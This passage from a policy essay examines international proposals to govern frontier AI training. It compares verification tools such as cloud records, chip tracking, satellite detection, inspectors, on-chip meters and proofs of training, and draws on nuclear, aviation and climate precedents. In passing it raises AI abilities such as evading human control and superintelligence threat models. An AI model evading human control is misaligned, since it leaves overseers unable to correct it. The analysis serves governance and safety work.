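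Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last stage of the plan. China might reasonably see this as a rival bloc that also carries out inspections. The whole scheme assumes that frontier training will keep needing increasing amounts of compute. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that.

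The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction and wants to stop developers from building it. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training and ban some research, while people keep using today's safe AI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This plan needs the strictest checks of any of these designs, since one secret training run could put the cheater far ahead. Compliance with the research ban would be even harder to check, because someone may be able to work out a useful idea about training on a whiteboard.

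### What company heads and lawyers proposed in 2026

In June and July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, finds that all three want outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. All three also want the United States in charge. The plan from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, goes furthest. It would let the government block a release and is based on the Federal Aviation Administration.

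According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government on 28 July to support work on tools for deliberately pacing frontier development. On 29 September they got a voluntary accord at the White House. It calls for internal safety controls, an oversight team and outside audits, but nothing in it legally compels the companies to act, according to Mahmood (2026) in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

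Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that states should respond to AI company heads' warnings with urgent joint legal efforts. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain how developers build and release models in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

Whether compliance can be checked depends a good deal on how diplomats word the rules. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. A promise to give 30 days' notice of any run above 10²⁶ operations is specific enough to verify in principle, unlike a promise to "train models safely".

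### How could anyone check?

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a test case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute, and to ban undeclared ones. Developers and cloud companies keep records that show any tampering. A joint office compares these records with lists of chips and asks for access when something doesn't match. The office could use several methods, none of which would be enough alone.

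| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and cloud records | Large runs on reported or rented chips | Unreported sites, false figures | Records exist, but few independent checks |
| Chip tracking | New chips that never reach their stated destination | Chips sold before tracking began | Feasible, but no worldwide register |
| Energy and satellite data | Large data centres | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Usable for large sites |
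| Inspectors and cameras | Missing chips and undeclared use at known sites | Sites nobody knows about | In use for some export checks |
| Meters built into chips | How much computation a chip has done | Older chips without meters | No working prototype |
| Secure tests and proofs of training | False descriptions of a declared model or run | Undeclared models and runs | Needs more research |

Developers' declarations of how much computing power they use can be checked against cloud companies' billing records, which list who rents which chips and for how long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates these records as usable now. But there are no such records for developers that use their own chips, and Ansari finds that European, American and British arrangements have all relied on developers' own figures.

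Software can also use a computing job's power and network use to classify whether it is AI training. Such programs have been right 95% of the time when nobody was trying to disguise the job. Suppose a program misses 5% of training runs and wrongly flags 5% of other jobs. If it examined 10,000 large computing jobs, of which 20 were undeclared training runs, it would flag 19 of the 20, but also about 500 jobs that were not training. Someone would have to investigate every flagged job.

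**Chip tracking** works best for chips that haven't been made yet, because so few factories can make them. Existing chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to small known firms, but at least several hundred thousand have no known owner. A 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 47,000 chips, so 200,000 missing chips could do four such runs at once.

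China has a particular reason not to declare its chips honestly. Mahmood writes that most of its computing power comes from American chips that Chinese companies smuggled in or use remotely. A full declaration would show the US government where its export controls had failed, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips already in China.

**Energy and satellite data.** Satellites can spot a data centre's cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can pick up its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 112 million chip-hours on the estimate given earlier, so a hidden site of that size would need:

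112 million ÷ 10,000 = 11,200 hours, or about 15 months

That is too slow to be much use at the frontier. But if better methods cut the necessary compute to a tenth, the same site would need about seven weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute requirement falls. They also find that existing proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. Another weakness of electricity data is that a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run. Ansari found no published study of how often this would cause false alarms.

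**Inspectors** can visit a data centre to count chips, install tamper-proof cameras and, as a last resort, cut the power, but they must first know where it is. They can do some of this work remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs of data centres in which an auditor directs the tour, and rates them as relatively established but relatively invasive. It suggests that practice with export controls could prepare these methods for a later AI agreement.

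**Meters on chips.** A meter could count operations directly. In one design, 10,000 tiny security blocks on each chip would track how much of a permitted allowance the owner had used. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the chip

There is therefore enough space for the meters, but introducing them would take years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips have them. If work began now, enough chips would have meters sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. H100 chips already contain counters, but these are meant for finding faults, and a dishonest owner could tamper with them.

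**Secure tests** would let an inspector check a model without seeing its weights. In a proof of training, the developer saves copies of the weights during the run and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each, so the developer cannot change the copies undetected later. The inspector picks some stages at random, and a secure computer repeats them. If a result doesn't match the next saved copy, the developer's declaration about the training was false. If the developer falsified 20 of 1,000 stages, an inspector who repeated 100 would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of them.

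A secure evaluation would put one country's model and another's test questions into a sealed computing environment and release only the score. A government could then test a foreign model for weapons knowledge without revealing its own classified questions. Ansari examined twenty tools and lists proof of training among the least mature, although it is one of the tools a treaty would need most.

### Three inspections or seven

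More thorough checks usually reveal more secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

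Daley expects AI to make this worse, because software that is better at spotting violations is also better at extracting secrets from the same records. For example, a minute-by-minute power log might confirm that a run was the declared one, but it might also show a rival how often the run crashed and how long each stage took. The developer could make the log less precise to hide these details, but then opponents of the agreement could cite the remaining doubt to demand more inspections.

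Perfect security may not be necessary. Ansari suggests copying the IAEA, whose seals only need to show inspectors when someone has broken them.

### Where the nuclear, aviation and climate comparisons fail

Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü once ran the international chemical weapons inspectorate. The precedents show that rivals can accept inspection, but each differs from AI in important ways.

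The nuclear comparison is stronger for chips than it first appears. Belfield notes that each product on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. The comparison is much weaker for trained models, because stolen uranium is missing from the store and the thief has only the amount taken, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place and the copy can be copied again. A chip treaty can therefore slow the development of the next model but does nothing about one that has already leaked.

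Civilian and military uses are easier to separate for uranium than for language models, because inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is but have no measurement that distinguishes a civilian model from a military one. Trager and colleagues' proposal excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect progress there to be slower. That makes an agreement easier to reach, but a government could then move its riskiest training run to the defence ministry. Governments also ran their own nuclear weapons programmes, whereas companies train the leading AI models, so an AI treaty works only if each state can control its companies.

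Inspections that rely on a country's declarations can miss undeclared activity. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq throughout the 1980s without finding the secret nuclear weapons programme that came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, because they mostly saw what Iraq had declared.

Aviation regulators can draw on a century of crash investigations, and a certified aircraft doesn't gain new abilities when its owner gives it different instructions, as a foundation model might. Airlines also lose customers when their planes crash, whereas a developer whose model harms strangers in another country may lose very few.

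An AI agreement should be easier to negotiate than a climate agreement, because there are about a dozen frontier AI developers and billions of sources of emissions. But it could tolerate less cheating, since a single developer might cause a limit on dangerous AI to fail, while no single power station can wreck the climate in a week. The UN's climate panel also works too slowly to be a good model for AI. It completed major assessments in 2014 and 2023, and at fivefold growth a year, training compute would increase almost two-million-fold over nine years. The UN's AI panel produced its first report within a year of the decision to create it, which is much closer to the speed required.

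### A cartel of leading states and firms?

People have good reason to suspect that the company heads' proposal would create a cartel. The company heads want a US-led body to decide which models are too dangerous, under rules that today's leading companies would probably help to write. A new developer would have to pay for the same tests with much less income. Other countries would lose access to a model whenever that body restricted it.

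Trager and colleagues try to reduce this risk by giving countries without frontier developers seats on the board and having the IAIO monitor companies for states that cannot afford to. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) would put the UN at the centre and make representation more equal. It also criticises export controls, and its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, who have an interest in loosening them.

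None of this fully solves the problem of how to divide voting power. Smaller states will call the body a cartel if the leading states can veto decisions, but the leading states may leave if smaller states can outvote them. A sensible compromise might let the host states block new limits on training but not the publication of test results.

### Could an institution move fast enough?

Trager and colleagues wanted states to settle the structure of the new organisation within six months of a summit, but three years later it does not exist. Belfield expected that the institutions he proposed might take decades to establish, though he thought the first steps had already been taken.

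A treaty doesn't have to contain every rule, however. States could agree on who sets the compute threshold and let technical staff change it every few months. Under the certification plan, national regulators could also act against a developer without waiting for an international vote.

Getting the treaty signed is probably the slower part. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, the useful work now is to draft texts that governments could adopt quickly, as they did after Chernobyl, and to develop tools for checking compliance, such as chip meters, which would take too long to invent after a disaster.

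### Would the host states agree?

In the week of the White House accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Mahmood reports that some American hawks would negotiate only after extending the US lead to as much as two years, hoping China would then accept worse terms. He is sceptical because past strategic weapons agreements came when the two sides were roughly equal or when one had decided it could not win, and they generally set the same limits for both.

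States sometimes accept unequal terms. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons while the other members agreed not to acquire any. But the countries with nuclear weapons gave up the least, which suggests that a country far ahead in AI would not volunteer for limits.

Giving advance notice is a smaller commitment than accepting a limit. Daley thinks it could suit both governments if neither expects a small lead to last, because each would gain some protection from surprise and could keep developing. A government that expected a decisive and lasting advantage would have no reason to give notice. Conditions for this agreement are fairly good now because the best Chinese models are only months behind American ones, but a two-year American lead would make them worse.

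Information about testing may be even easier to exchange, since neither government would have to let an inspector in. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that the two countries share ways of detecting dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. They would do this through official talks and, for less sensitive matters, unofficial ones.

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for even a narrow agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". This criticism has some basis in history, since the 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after joining it. Still, a promise to test whether every frontier model can help with pathogens would be easier to check than a promise never to make biological weapons, because there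 are few developers and the tests leave records.

### Starting with a small group

Trager and colleagues propose that a few states begin and others join later. This would be quicker and would put pressure on wider talks, since a state that blocked a global agreement would know the others could go ahead without it.

The group could consist of the two main host states, the United States and China. Since they have most of the world's AI compute, an agreement between them on advance notice would cover most large training runs. Everyone else would have to trust them to pass on the warnings.

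The group could instead consist of customers, such as the EU, Japan, Britain and Canada, which could accept one another's safety tests and refuse to buy models that fail. They could not inspect a training run in California, and their influence would depend on how much their demands cost the developer. Norvia's developer would accept a rule costing it €200 million a year if the group accounted for more than 4% of its earnings, but it would accept a limit on training costing €2 billion a year only if the group accounted for more than 40%. A group of customers could therefore probably secure outside testing, but it is unlikely to secure limits on training unless a host state joins.
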